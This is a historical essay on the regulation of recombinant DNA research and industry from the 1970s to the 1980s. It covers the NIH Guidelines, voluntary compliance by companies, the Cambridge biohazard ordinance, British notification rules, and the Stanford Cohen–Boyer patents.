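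The rules made the artificial gene more valuable because its owners did not need a P4 laboratory. On the whole, they deserved that advantage. The NIH had already tied its precautions to how much biologists knew about the DNA, and relaxing them for a gene with a completely known sequence extended that principle. Genentech's method also avoided most of the risk that worried the NIH, so the advantage was not a loophole.

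Private money was a different kind of gap in the safety rules. But Klee's point about Genentech's own funds and warehouse does not apply to the somatostatin experiment, which proved the method. The company had no premises then, and the work took place at UCSF and City of Hope.

It fits the insulin work of 1978 better, as Kleid's experience suggests. Before joining Genentech, Kleid worked on federal grants at the Stanford Research Institute, where he wanted to clone the lac operator, a short, harmless piece of bacterial DNA. Getting permission took a year. The institute had no biosafety committee, so Kleid had to help set one up, and a vice president objected that the work might bring back the protesters who had nearly closed the institute during the Vietnam War. A private company could skip the committee, though it might still have had to consider the risk of protests.

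The safety rules clearly slowed the university teams, but they may have delayed human insulin itself by only a few months or not at all. UCSF had the rat gene by March 1977 and could have moved on to the human gene much sooner without the P4 requirement. Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar, which seems right. But a UCSF team with the human gene in 1977 would still have had to get bacteria to make the right protein from it. Nobody had managed this with a human hormone until somatostatin, and Riggs recalls that earlier attempts with foreign genes had produced only "garbage".

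Klee's claim that regulation almost destroyed Genentech is therefore hard to accept for this period. The strictest rules applied to its competitors, which gave the tiny company time to catch up with two of the best laboratories in the country. This advantage did not last long, because by late 1978 the NIH had begun to relax its requirements for DNA from higher organisms.

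## Whether companies followed the NIH rules when no law required it

Most companies promised to follow the NIH Guidelines, although no federal law required it. Several asked the NIH for permission before growing recombinant bacteria in bulk, and in 1981 analysts working for Congress knew of no company that had broken the rules. But the NIH had few ways to detect violations and could not punish companies for them.

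### Failed attempts to bind companies

The only penalty for breaking the rules was the loss of federal money, and *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* (McGarity and Bayer, 1983) found that the NIH had imposed it just once. The offender was apparently Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for an inherited blood disease. According to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the penalties affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years.

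The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, explains in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) that an institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the NIH Guidelines in all such research, whoever paid for it. The Guidelines therefore usually covered experiments that a company sponsored at a university.

Officials knew before the Guidelines came out that the rules would not reach everyone. In May 1976 the NIH urged the health secretary, David Mathews, to have President Ford bring the federal agencies together on the subject. Mathews agreed, but the White House did nothing for months, Fredrickson recalls. In July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged Ford in a letter to explore "every possible measure" for making all sectors of research follow the rules. Ford acted in September, and a committee of agencies that funded the research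 or might regulate it met soon afterwards.

Extending the rules to companies was harder than applying them to federal grantees. In March 1977 the committee reported that existing laws could reach parts of the work, but that no combination of them clearly covered all of it. If an agency stretched its powers, someone could challenge it in court. The committee therefore recommended a new law and listed what it should contain. (Fredrickson dates this report to May 1977, but he also says that a bill based on it reached the Senate on 1 April.)

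Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had already introduced the first bill, S. 621, in February. Kennedy introduced S. 1217, which was based on the committee's advice, for the Carter administration and then radically rewrote it. Other proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to banning all the research pending a risk assessment. On 23 February the NIH invited leading scientists to read extracts from the planned legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that the scientists had shown little interest until then, but they and their professional societies were soon lobbying hard.

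S. 1217 and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Talbot attributes this to disagreement over the bills' content. One dispute was whether federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. Fredrickson thought a patchwork of local laws was among the most serious threats of the period, while others fought hard to keep local powers.

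The bills' chances also fell as time passed. In June 1977 the experts at Falmouth agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless, and in October Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, had S. 1217 set aside. The scientists who lobbied Congress were defending university laboratories, which would have to follow the NIH Guidelines with or without a new law. Companies would have to follow them only if a law passed, so they gained more from the bills' failure than the universities did.

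Talbot and Fredrickson give different numbers of bills because they counted different things. Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone, including every bill "on the topic of recombinant DNA". Fredrickson counts 12 for the whole Congress of 1977 and 1978, but includes only bills "to regulate" the research. Talbot's extra bills probably called for studies without imposing rules.

In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed a much milder bill, S. 2234, which would only have required companies and others outside the Guidelines to tell the health secretary what they were doing. Congress took no action on that bill either, according to Johnson.

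When the NIH issued its revised Guidelines in December 1978, Joseph Califano, who had succeeded Mathews, asked the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and others to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. The FDA immediately announced that it intended to propose regulations, but two years later it was still working out a policy, which would cover products rather than laboratories. The EPA was funding studies of what might happen if modified organisms got into the environment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, expected to need about two more years to decide what to do. None of these agencies had a statute written for laboratory research, as the interagency committee had warned in 1977.

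### Part VI of the Guidelines

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the Guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH money, but Califano stayed with a voluntary scheme. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, cites the minutes of a meeting between the health department's chief lawyer and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association on 25 May 1979, two days after the RAC's meeting ended. Drug companies had good access to the department. Officials were already drafting the voluntary scheme, however, so the timing does not show that the companies changed Califano's mind.

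The NIH's voluntary compliance program became Part VI of the Guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its experiments with the NIH, ask what the rules required, and get a new combination of bacterium and vector certified. It could also submit the names of its biosafety committee members, and the NIH would check that the committee met the same requirements as a university's.

Companies worried most about trade secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records, and companies could not be sure that its exception for commercial secrets would cover theirs. Norman Latker, a lawyer at the health department (HEW), reported in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that two official advisory bodies had found the protection unpredictable. Part VI therefore let a company show its papers to the department's information officer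 before filing them. If the officer thought the government would have to release them, the company got them back. The NIH also consulted the company on the wording of any public notice, and the RAC discussed applications that contained trade secrets in closed session.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought this secrecy had drawbacks. A company could withhold information the RAC needed, even if the department did not accept that the information was a trade secret. Some RAC members also objected to closed sessions and did not attend them, so the committee lost their knowledge and dissent.

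The NIH could not penalize a company that broke its promise to follow the rules. It granted some early applications on condition that it could inspect the plant, and it inspected at least one. From September 1980 the company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met the standard, and RAC members could visit only to gather information. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She objected that the RAC was giving industrial projects a stamp of approval when it had no authority over them.

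### Permission to grow more than 10 litres

The 10-litre limit on cultures was the rule that mattered most to companies. Ten litres is plenty for most experiments but far too little to supply a country with insulin. The 1978 Guidelines prohibited larger cultures unless the DNA was "rigorously characterized and the absence of harmful sequences established", and the NIH, not the company, decided whether an application met that test. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) began reviewing companies' applications in September 1979. Talbot reports that proposals to make human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon all won approval.

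A company that wanted to make insulin in early 1980 had to go through these stages:

1. **Local registration.** The company registered the project with its own biosafety committee and put a copy of the document in its application.
2. **The application.** It described the inserted DNA, its laboratory practices and its containment equipment. In April 1980 the NIH published three levels of containment for large-scale work. It also asked companies to appoint a safety officer and, for the riskier projects, to monitor workers' health.
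3. **RAC review.** The committee, which met every three months, considered whether the DNA was safe and the proposed containment suitable. The first question was fairly easy for insulin, because the chemists at City of Hope had built the genes to a known sequence. The second was harder. The RAC had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, and in March 1980 its members were unsure which safety regulations already covered drug companies' fermentation tanks.
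4. **Approval.** The RAC made a recommendation, and the NIH director took the final decision.
5. **Expansion.** The company needed new approval each time it moved the same project to a larger volume. Many people in industry thought this unnecessary.

In September 1980 the RAC shortened the second stage so that a company no longer had to describe its equipment and only had to name the containment level it would use. This was sensible, since the committee knew little about the equipment, but it meant that nobody outside the company would check the design beforehand.

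### What is known about compliance

By mid-1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with the NIH, which suggests that following the Guidelines had become normal practice in the industry. But registration proves only that a committee existed and had the right members, not that it worked carefully. Talbot does not say how many companies were using recombinant DNA, so the 51 could be nearly all of them or only half. Some may also have been legally required to follow the Guidelines, because a few places, including Berkeley and New York State, had made them law.

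The applications to exceed 10 litres are better evidence, since each one took time and exposed the company's plans to outsiders. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions drug companies that fell behind schedule because they had to build better containment facilities. It admits that such information was scanty, but what there was suggests that some companies followed the rules even when doing so was inconvenient.

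McGarity and Bayer write that many companies agreed to follow the Guidelines but "declined to adhere" to the ban on large-scale work, which is hard to reconcile with the approvals that Talbot lists. They cite nothing for the refusal. Their evidence that companies accepted the other rules is testimony from 1977, two years before the RAC reviewed its first company application. They may mean only that companies would not accept a flat ban, which is compatible with asking for exceptions. They do not name any company that went ahead with large-scale work without asking.

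The RAC rejected at least one application, though it is unclear whether a company or a university had submitted it. The applicants had not mentioned that the species supplying the DNA could make a powerful nerve poison. The committee found out only because one member happened to know the species.

By early 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three breaches of the rules, none of which had threatened anyone's health, and it had no evidence of any by a company. It said the low number might mean either that people were following the rules or that violations were going undiscovered. The second possibility is harder to rule out for companies than for universities. Rumours led to the discovery of the UCSF breach, and in a later case the researcher's own graduate students seem to have raised the first questions. A company's employees had more reason to keep quiet, and its competitors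 knew less about its work.

### Why companies had reason to comply

Companies had self-interested reasons to follow the Guidelines. If a modified organism had escaped and hurt someone, a court would probably have treated the NIH rules as the standard of reasonable care and found a company that ignored them negligent. Companies also wanted to avoid new legislation, and a scandal would have revived the bills in Congress. RAC approval could reassure a worried public, which is partly why King disliked giving it. The large-scale precautions were not especially burdensome for drug companies, which already took similar measures to keep stray microbes out of their products.

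Patents were a smaller incentive. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that inventors could get a patent up to six months sooner if they asked for special treatment. Those actively doing recombinant DNA research also had to certify that they followed the NIH Guidelines, but they could leave out any rule that would make them lose trade secrets or patent rights.

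These motives varied in strength between companies and over time. The Office of Technology Assessment worried about latecomers, which had not experienced the period when a federal law seemed inevitable and might take shortcuts to catch up. This worry was reasonable, because the threat of legislation was greatest in 1977, when only a handful of companies were using the technique, and had faded by the time investors were putting large sums into new ones.

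### The rules become easier to follow

Meanwhile, the NIH was asking less and less of everyone:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for the safest, and a procedure for making further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with E. coli K-12, and for many researchers no need to notify anyone but the local committee |
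| November 1980 | No federal registration or review for about 97% of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption of most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

The scientific case for these changes rested first on the Falmouth meeting and on further workshops about viruses and plant diseases. The NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. The results suggested that the usual laboratory organisms were unlikely to infect people or to pass their DNA to organisms that could. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had favoured strict controls, changed his mind in 1977 after doing research of his own. Talbot still knew of no actual hazard in 1983, though the NIH had conceded in 1981 that it still had too little data to judge the risk in a few areas.

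Wright argues that social interests, including those of companies and governments, settled the matter, rather than the resolution of technical problems. The drug industry was pressing for changes to the rules by November 1976, according to a newspaper report that Wright cites. But the important change in scientists' views of K-12 came in 1977, before commercial genetic engineering had much funding, and it justified lower containment in both university and company laboratories.

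Wright's argument is more persuasive about the loss of oversight. Until November 1980, institutions had to file a document with the NIH for the 15 to 20% of experiments that the agency thought riskiest. The NIH then dropped this requirement, which ended almost all central monitoring. The evidence that E. coli K-12 was harmless did not show that the government could stop tracking who was doing the remaining experiments. It also did not settle whether factory production was safe, and the government was still studying the risk to workers.

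The relaxation also affects how much credit companies deserve for following the rules. Part VI began in the same month that the NIH lowered the requirements for K-12, the organism that most early manufacturers were likely to use. By the middle of 1981, a company could follow the Guidelines in its K-12 laboratory with hardly any special precautions. Companies' good record therefore comes mostly from a time when compliance was easy. It is much less certain how they would have behaved under the 1976 rules, since Genentech had avoided the need for a P4 laboratory by using artificial genes.

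In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines mandatory for universities, rejecting a proposal by David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make them voluntary. They remained voluntary for companies. *Watch on human experiments* (1984) reports that the RAC wanted to review any transfer of recombinant DNA into people and any release of modified organisms into the environment, and that industry had again agreed to follow its procedures. The Guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section headed "Voluntary Compliance".

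## Whether binding rules in Cambridge and Britain drove companies away

Cambridge, Massachusetts, became the centre of the biotechnology industry even though the city made the NIH Guidelines compulsory in 1977, whoever paid for the research. This suggests that binding law does not necessarily drive a young industry out. But the rules were milder by the time companies arrived, and the first company to come helped to rewrite them. Britain, which used national workplace safety law from 1978, is a weaker test because it required less of laboratories.

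### A citizens' board and a city law

In early 1976 Harvard wanted to turn part of its biology building into a P3 laboratory. Scheffler recounts that it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and in June an exposé in the *Boston Phoenix* reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing enemy of the university. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), and later extended it by three more months.

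The council also appointed a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research (Cambridge Day). They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", yet it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under slightly tighter rules than the NIH's.

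On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on all such experiments in the city and went beyond them in several ways:

- It prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered too risky for P3 with EK2, and required EK2 for all P3 work.
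- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, and test their bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's biosafety committee needed a member from the technical staff and a community member approved by a city health board.
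- If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to review and approve the work.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

These rules did send some research away. They ruled out work that needed a P4 laboratory, so Gilbert's group went to Britain to try to clone the human insulin gene. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." The health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that many local biologists felt severely handicapped, but he thought that if they lacked organisms safe enough for the work, they had a reason to create some.

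### Biogen negotiates with the city

Biogen grew out of a 1978 meeting in Geneva of scientists including Gilbert. It was headquartered in Switzerland and had laboratories in several countries, so that no single government could stop its work. When it began planning an American laboratory in January 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge committee would restrict the laboratory, and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen told Cambridge officials that their city was "only a preference".

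Scheffler's study of the company's internal documents suggests this was partly a bluff. The company's American scientific advisers insisted on being near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. A vice president had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. Cambridge had stricter rules, but the "battle" there was over, whereas nobody knew what the other towns would do.

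When Biogen sent its letter of inquiry, Cambridge had no rules in force. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to function. The letter brought the mistake to light. It is good evidence that Biogen wanted the legal position settled before it spent millions of dollars on a building, but weaker evidence that the company wanted strict rules, since the city would probably have noticed the gap eventually.

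The council recalled the review board to write rules for manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* suggested that these might be strict enough to force Biogen out. Vellucci pointed out that a company without federal money could ignore the NIH and "just tell us to go to hell". Residents worried about the sewers because some pipes near the site were wooden, leaky and more than a century old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it, and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it refused to let the city review its permit every year, because it might lose the permit after building the plant.

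In April 1981 the council voted eight to one for a new ordinance that replaced annual permit reviews with annual inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that an amendment made companies and universities share the cost of enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Biogen had influenced the law that would govern it, which fits the commercial capture reading, but the city had also won commitments that no federal agency could have demanded.

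In June 1982, while Biogen was seeking permission for a pilot plant, one of its technicians accidentally poured five gallons of genetically modified E. coli down a sink. Biogen's president had to take samples from nearby sewers and answer pointed questions from officials, but the plant opened the following year.

### How permits and inspections work

At first Cambridge approved each research project. Since 1981 it has approved the premises and safety arrangements, and left individual experiments to each institution's biosafety committee. Harvard and MIT each need only one permit, according to Cambridge Day.

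Sam Lipson, who has chaired the city's committee since 1998, describes the process in *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2003):

1. **Presentation.** The applicant attends one of the committee's monthly meetings and explains which genes it will alter and which cells and vectors it will use. It also supplies floor plans, a plan for monitoring workers' health, and contracts for waste removal and pest control.
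2. **Site visit.** City staff, sometimes with committee members, check the laboratory's equipment, warning signs and waste containers.
3. **Continuing checks.** The company sends the city the minutes of its biosafety committee. It needs an amended permit if it moves its laboratory or changes the containment level.

The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, requires companies to renew their permits every year. But the city can refuse renewal only if the company has seriously broken the rules, and only after a hearing. The health commissioner can close a laboratory without a hearing if there is an immediate and severe threat. The 1993 version also keeps the NIH Guidelines in force in Cambridge even if the NIH abolishes them.

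The number of permits in Cambridge has grown steadily. The city had issued 24 when Chalfen's *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* was published in 1990, and Lipson counted fifty biotechnology licences in 2003. Companies now hold 130 permits, according to Cambridge Day. Most factories went elsewhere, but Chalfen attributes this to the city's dense population and expensive land.

### What neighbouring towns did

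Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, first tried to open a laboratory in two cities that had no rules. In late 1980 it chose a building in Somerville. Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the roughly 200 residents who came to discuss the plan were not reassured. The city's aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to ban the research, so the company gave up on the site.

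Genetics Institute then turned to Boston, where people in the Mission Hill neighbourhood were already fighting a power plant planned for the local hospitals. Hundreds attended hearings on the laboratory, and Boston adopted rules much like Cambridge's. The company still opened there, but the site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Vellucci, who by now was keen on the jobs and taxes, privately warned its chief executive to expect harsh public criticism, "but don't worry I want you here".

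Other towns adopted similar laws. Waltham's, from January 1981, bans P4 work and sets a $200 daily fine (City of Waltham (1981)). As later amended, it also protects work already under way from new health rules unless the city first holds a public hearing. The City of Newton's *Recombinant DNA Research* likewise makes the NIH Guidelines binding. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade association, later offered towns a model ordinance that resembled Cambridge's. In 2009 it began rating towns' readiness for biotechnology from bronze to platinum, and a Cambridge-style ordinance was the surest way to earn a platinum rating.

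Towns around Boston were therefore adopting rules to compete for companies, the opposite of what one would expect if companies simply wanted the weakest rules. But having a rule did not guarantee enforcement. Lipson noted in 2003 that Boston had an ordinance almost identical to Cambridge's but had let its public biosafety committee lapse.

### Settled rules or nearby universities?

Scheffler argues that settled rules made lenders and landlords more willing to commit money to laboratories. Timing also mattered to young companies such as Repligen, which had promised in its business plan to have a working laboratory by 23 January 1986. The Cambridge committee scheduled the final inspection for two days before that deadline. A town still debating whether to allow the research could not have scheduled an inspection.

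Borrowing was still hard, even with a clear permit process. In 1992 the finance chief of Vertex, a Cambridge company, complained that banks would rather lend to a pizzeria with revenue. Repligen's landlord, David Clem, had mortgaged his home to help pay for the building and accepted shares from risky tenants. Clem later became the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023). A developer willing to take such risks may have helped early companies as much as the ordinance did.

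The universities better explain why companies came to the area at all. Biogen's advisers wanted to be near them, and the founders of Genetics Institute hoped to stay within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. Local professors started some of the companies, and the universities supplied trained staff, as MIT acknowledges in its account of Scheffler's work.

Genetics Institute had great trouble in Somerville and Boston, where the lack of settled rules gave opponents an opening. Distance from Harvard cannot explain the trouble, since both sites were close to the university or its medical school. The most plausible account is that the universities drew companies to the area and the rules then helped Cambridge win them from its neighbours. Companies also flourished around San Francisco, where local rules were generally looser, so local law was not essential to the industry's growth.

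### Britain's duty to notify

Britain had a national system. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, in which scientists, employers, trade unionists and representatives of the public advised on precautions for experiments. From 1 August 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act also required anyone planning to carry out genetic manipulation to give notice (Hansard (1978)). Because this duty came from workplace safety law rather than a research grant, it applied regardless of who funded the work. Senator Stevenson's failed bill of 1980 would have created a similar duty for American companies.

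Notification is a light burden. The 1978 rules covered only laboratory work, according to Stewart, in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*. When a member of Parliament asked why they did not also control how people used the products, a minister replied that the 1974 Act already protected against those hazards. If a company stayed in Britain under such rules, we would learn little about how it would respond to a law that could stop its experiments.

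Putting oversight in statute did not keep it strict either. Wright describes how controls rose and fell in both Britain and the United States. But Britain later revised its law, and Stewart reports a proposal to make scientists seek permission for experiments. The UK Government's *Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* covered both risk assessment and notification.

A company that left the United States or Britain could also easily have met similar rules abroad. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) studied the responses of 32 countries and found that many borrowed and adapted American or British safeguards.

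### How seriously to take threats to leave

Some companies moved to avoid local rules, though not far. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company looked for space in South San Francisco because it feared other communities would demand regulation. People in Berkeley, across the bay, were marching and chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them.

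Such moves disrupted a company little, because it could keep its staff and university contacts. A single town therefore had more reason to fear losing a company than a state or national government did. Even so, officials should be cautious about believing such threats. Biogen was telling Cambridge that it could go elsewhere while its own advisers were saying that it needed to be in Cambridge.

Cambridge is strong evidence against the claim that any binding law will drive an industry away. It does not show how companies would have reacted to the 1977 ordinance at its strictest, because the NIH had relaxed many of its requirements before Biogen arrived. Harvard and MIT also gave companies an unusually strong reason to stay in Cambridge. Companies that ruled out the city from the start would not appear in its permit records. Even in 1990, two-thirds of companies surveyed in Massachusetts worried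 that local regulation would be an obstacle.

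## Whether patents could serve as a safety control

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, or sell them a licence with conditions attached. In the mid-1970s, this suggested a way to reach companies that were free to ignore the NIH Guidelines. If Stanford owned the basic method of gene splicing, it could refuse a licence to any company that would not follow the rules. Doogab Yi notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that people had made similar arguments for patents on medicines and nuclear technology. Stanford got its patents, and hundreds of companies took licences. But Stanford had weakened the safety condition by the time they signed, and there is no sign that Stanford ever enforced it.

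### An application during the moratorium

Niels Reimers, who had founded Stanford's licensing office, learned about gene splicing from a May 1974 *New York Times* report that Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, a graduate student of Berg's, had copied frog DNA in bacteria. He telephoned Cohen, who did not want a patent. In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (1998), Reimers recalls telling Cohen that companies would not pay to develop recombinant insulin without some protection from competitors, and that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow safety guidelines. Yi thinks Cohen was persuaded instead by the argument that universities should not leave all the profits from their research to industry.

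Cohen described the invention to Reimers's office in June 1974. A month later he and Boyer signed the Berg letter. In August Reimers assured Latker, at the health department, that Stanford would take great care to prevent misuse, but conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

American law gave inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent. Cohen and Boyer had published their first paper on the method in November 1973, and Reimers needed agreement from the University of California and three funders. He filed in November 1974, a week before the deadline. Because the paper had already appeared, Stanford could seek patent rights only in the United States.

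The moratorium covered certain experiments, not patents, so the application did not break it. It was still awkward, because Berg was asking biologists everywhere to wait while his own university tried to patent the method, and he was very upset. In February 1975 he and others at Stanford discussed dropping the application or handing it to an outside organisation, but the university went ahead.

### Morrow and Helling refuse to sign

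Stanford's patent attorney asked the co-authors of the key papers to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow refused, as did Robert Helling, a University of Michigan biologist who had worked with Boyer while on sabbatical.

In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer why he was not a co-inventor, and how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. He insisted that other scientists must be able to do recombinant DNA research "without restraint by your patent". Helling argued that even a narrow list of inventors had to include himself, Morrow, and Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis, who had worked together on the EcoRI method. According to Helling, Cohen refused to discuss the application with him at Asilomar.

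Helling's claim to be an inventor failed because, under patent law, the inventor is the person who has the idea. Reimers explains that someone can do all the laboratory work and still not be an inventor. The University of Michigan took up Helling's case, but Cohen and Boyer testified about what he had done, and Stanford kept them as the only inventors.

These objections concerned credit and access, not safety. But Morrow's demand conflicted with using patents as a safety control. Many of the feared accidents could happen in a research laboratory, and a patent owner who left researchers alone could not prevent those.

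### What Stanford promised and what Reimers doubted

Most molecular biologists learned of the patent application later. At a symposium at MIT in June 1976, someone asked whether anyone was patenting DNA cloning, and David Baltimore, the chair, invited Cohen to reply. Cohen said Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines, and that the patent therefore let the university ensure the work was safe. Some of the audience suspected Cohen of trying to control the field. Soon afterwards he told Reimers that he would not object if Stanford abandoned the patent.

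Less than four weeks before the symposium, Reimers (1976) had taken a much more modest view in a confidential draft, *Licensing Plan*. He thought licensing might discourage some dangerous commercial research, because a prudent company would not spend heavily on a product without being sure of the rights to sell it. But he wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a licence, or stop a licensee from doing hazardous research or having an accident. He proposed asking companies to say that they understood the hazards and would take appropriate precautions.

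Reimers also worried about Stanford's reputation. If a dangerous microbe escaped, people might blame the universities for profiting from genetic engineering, even if their licences had nothing to do with the escape. One aim of the plan was to minimise controversy over the hazards. A safety clause would therefore have been useful to Stanford whether or not it made anyone safer, though this does not show that Cohen's promise was insincere.

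Later in June, Robert Rosenzweig, a Stanford vice president, asked Donald Fredrickson for the NIH's opinion. Rosenzweig (1976) pointed out that Stanford had started the process with the knowledge and consent of the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Fredrickson consulted scientists, companies and others, and the results appear in the National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). The options included:

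- requiring universities to give any such patents to the public, which nobody supported;
- transferring the inventions to the government, which four members of the RAC and some others favoured;
- letting universities keep their patents but making compliance with the NIH Guidelines a condition of every licence.

Most of the companies that replied could accept the third option, at least until Congress passed a law. It was harder to settle who would monitor the licensees. One respondent noted that universities had no means of doing so, so the government would have to. Another thought the universities should, because the government did not usually police patent licences.

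Fredrickson concluded that licences were no substitute for legislation but were worth using in the meantime. In March 1978 he told Stanford to proceed, on condition that it licensed only companies that promised to follow the NIH's containment standards. The NIH held that anyone could use a patented invention for research without paying. If that was right, a company might not need a licence until it moved from research to production, and the safety condition would not apply to its early experiments.

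### Faster patents for companies that complied

In January 1977 the Commerce Department, which runs the Patent Office, tried another approach by offering faster examination to inventors who certified that they followed the NIH Guidelines. The offer also applied to foreign inventors, who filed more than half of the high-technology applications in the United States. The benefit was small because the offer shortened the wait without making the examination less strict. The published order required a statement from the applicant but did not mention inspections.

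Applicants who used the exception for trade secrets and patent rights had to explain why. The department defended the exception in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. The NIH Guidelines required scientists to describe their experiments to the government, and if the government released those descriptions, the release could legally count as publication. A company could then lose its patent rights in most foreign countries and would have only a year to apply in the United States. The department feared that companies would refuse the offer or rush their experiments to meet the deadline. The second worry was reasonable because rushing laboratory work is dangerous.

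The offer lasted less than two months in its original form. Some people mistakenly thought that the Commerce Department had excused private researchers from a legal duty, and members of Congress complained. Califano, the health secretary, asked the department to withdraw the offer, and on 9 March 1977 the department suspended it except for inventions that would make the research safer. Later that month, most members of the interagency committee on recombinant DNA wanted to bring it back, because it would encourage private and foreign researchers to comply while Congress considered a law. Califano had still not acted by November, according to the National Institutes of Health. He was waiting for legislation, which Congress never passed.

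### Diamond v. Chakrabarty

At that time the Patent Office would not grant patents on living organisms, apart from certain plants. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had applied for a patent on a bacterium that could break down crude oil. He had transferred several natural plasmids, which helped digest different parts of the oil, into a single strain of *Pseudomonas* without using gene splicing.

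In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Chakrabarty could patent the bacterium itself. Patent law covers any new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter", and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that a microbe made by human ingenuity fits that description even though it is alive. The four dissenters thought Congress had passed special laws for plants because ordinary patents did not cover living things, and that it had deliberately left bacteria out.

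Opponents had urged the Court to consider the dangers of genetic engineering, including disease, pollution and a loss of respect for human life. Burger refused for two reasons. Scientists had already done a great deal of this research without knowing whether they could patent the results, so denying patents would probably not stop it or remove its risks. Patents would at most affect its pace. He also thought that judges were not equipped to decide whether the fears were justified, and that Congress should do so.

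Burger's first point concerns refusing patents altogether, which leaves everyone free to use an invention. A granted patent lets its owner exclude others, and the ruling left open whether an owner could use that power to make research safer. Burger also left questions of safety to Congress, but Congress had failed to pass a safety law, and the courts would not use patent law to make up for it.

The decision helped Stanford, though less than people often suppose. Stanford had split its application into one for the method and one for the modified organisms. It received the method patent on 2 December 1980, and Reimers says this would have happened whatever the Court decided. The patents on organisms followed in 1984 and 1988.

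### The Bayh–Dole Act came too late to explain the patents

The Bayh–Dole Act, which lets universities own inventions made with federal money, did not lead to the Cohen–Boyer patents, though accounts of university patenting sometimes credit it. President Carter signed the act on 12 December 1980, ten days after Stanford received the first of the patents and six years after it applied.

Stanford relied on an institutional patent agreement, an earlier contract with the health department that gave the university the first option to own whatever its researchers invented with the department's grants. The National Science Foundation let the NIH take the lead, and the American Cancer Society, which had never given up its rights to an invention, agreed to the same arrangement. By late 1977 the department had 72 such agreements. Universities without one had to petition for each invention, and the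 department had granted 162 of 178 petitions.

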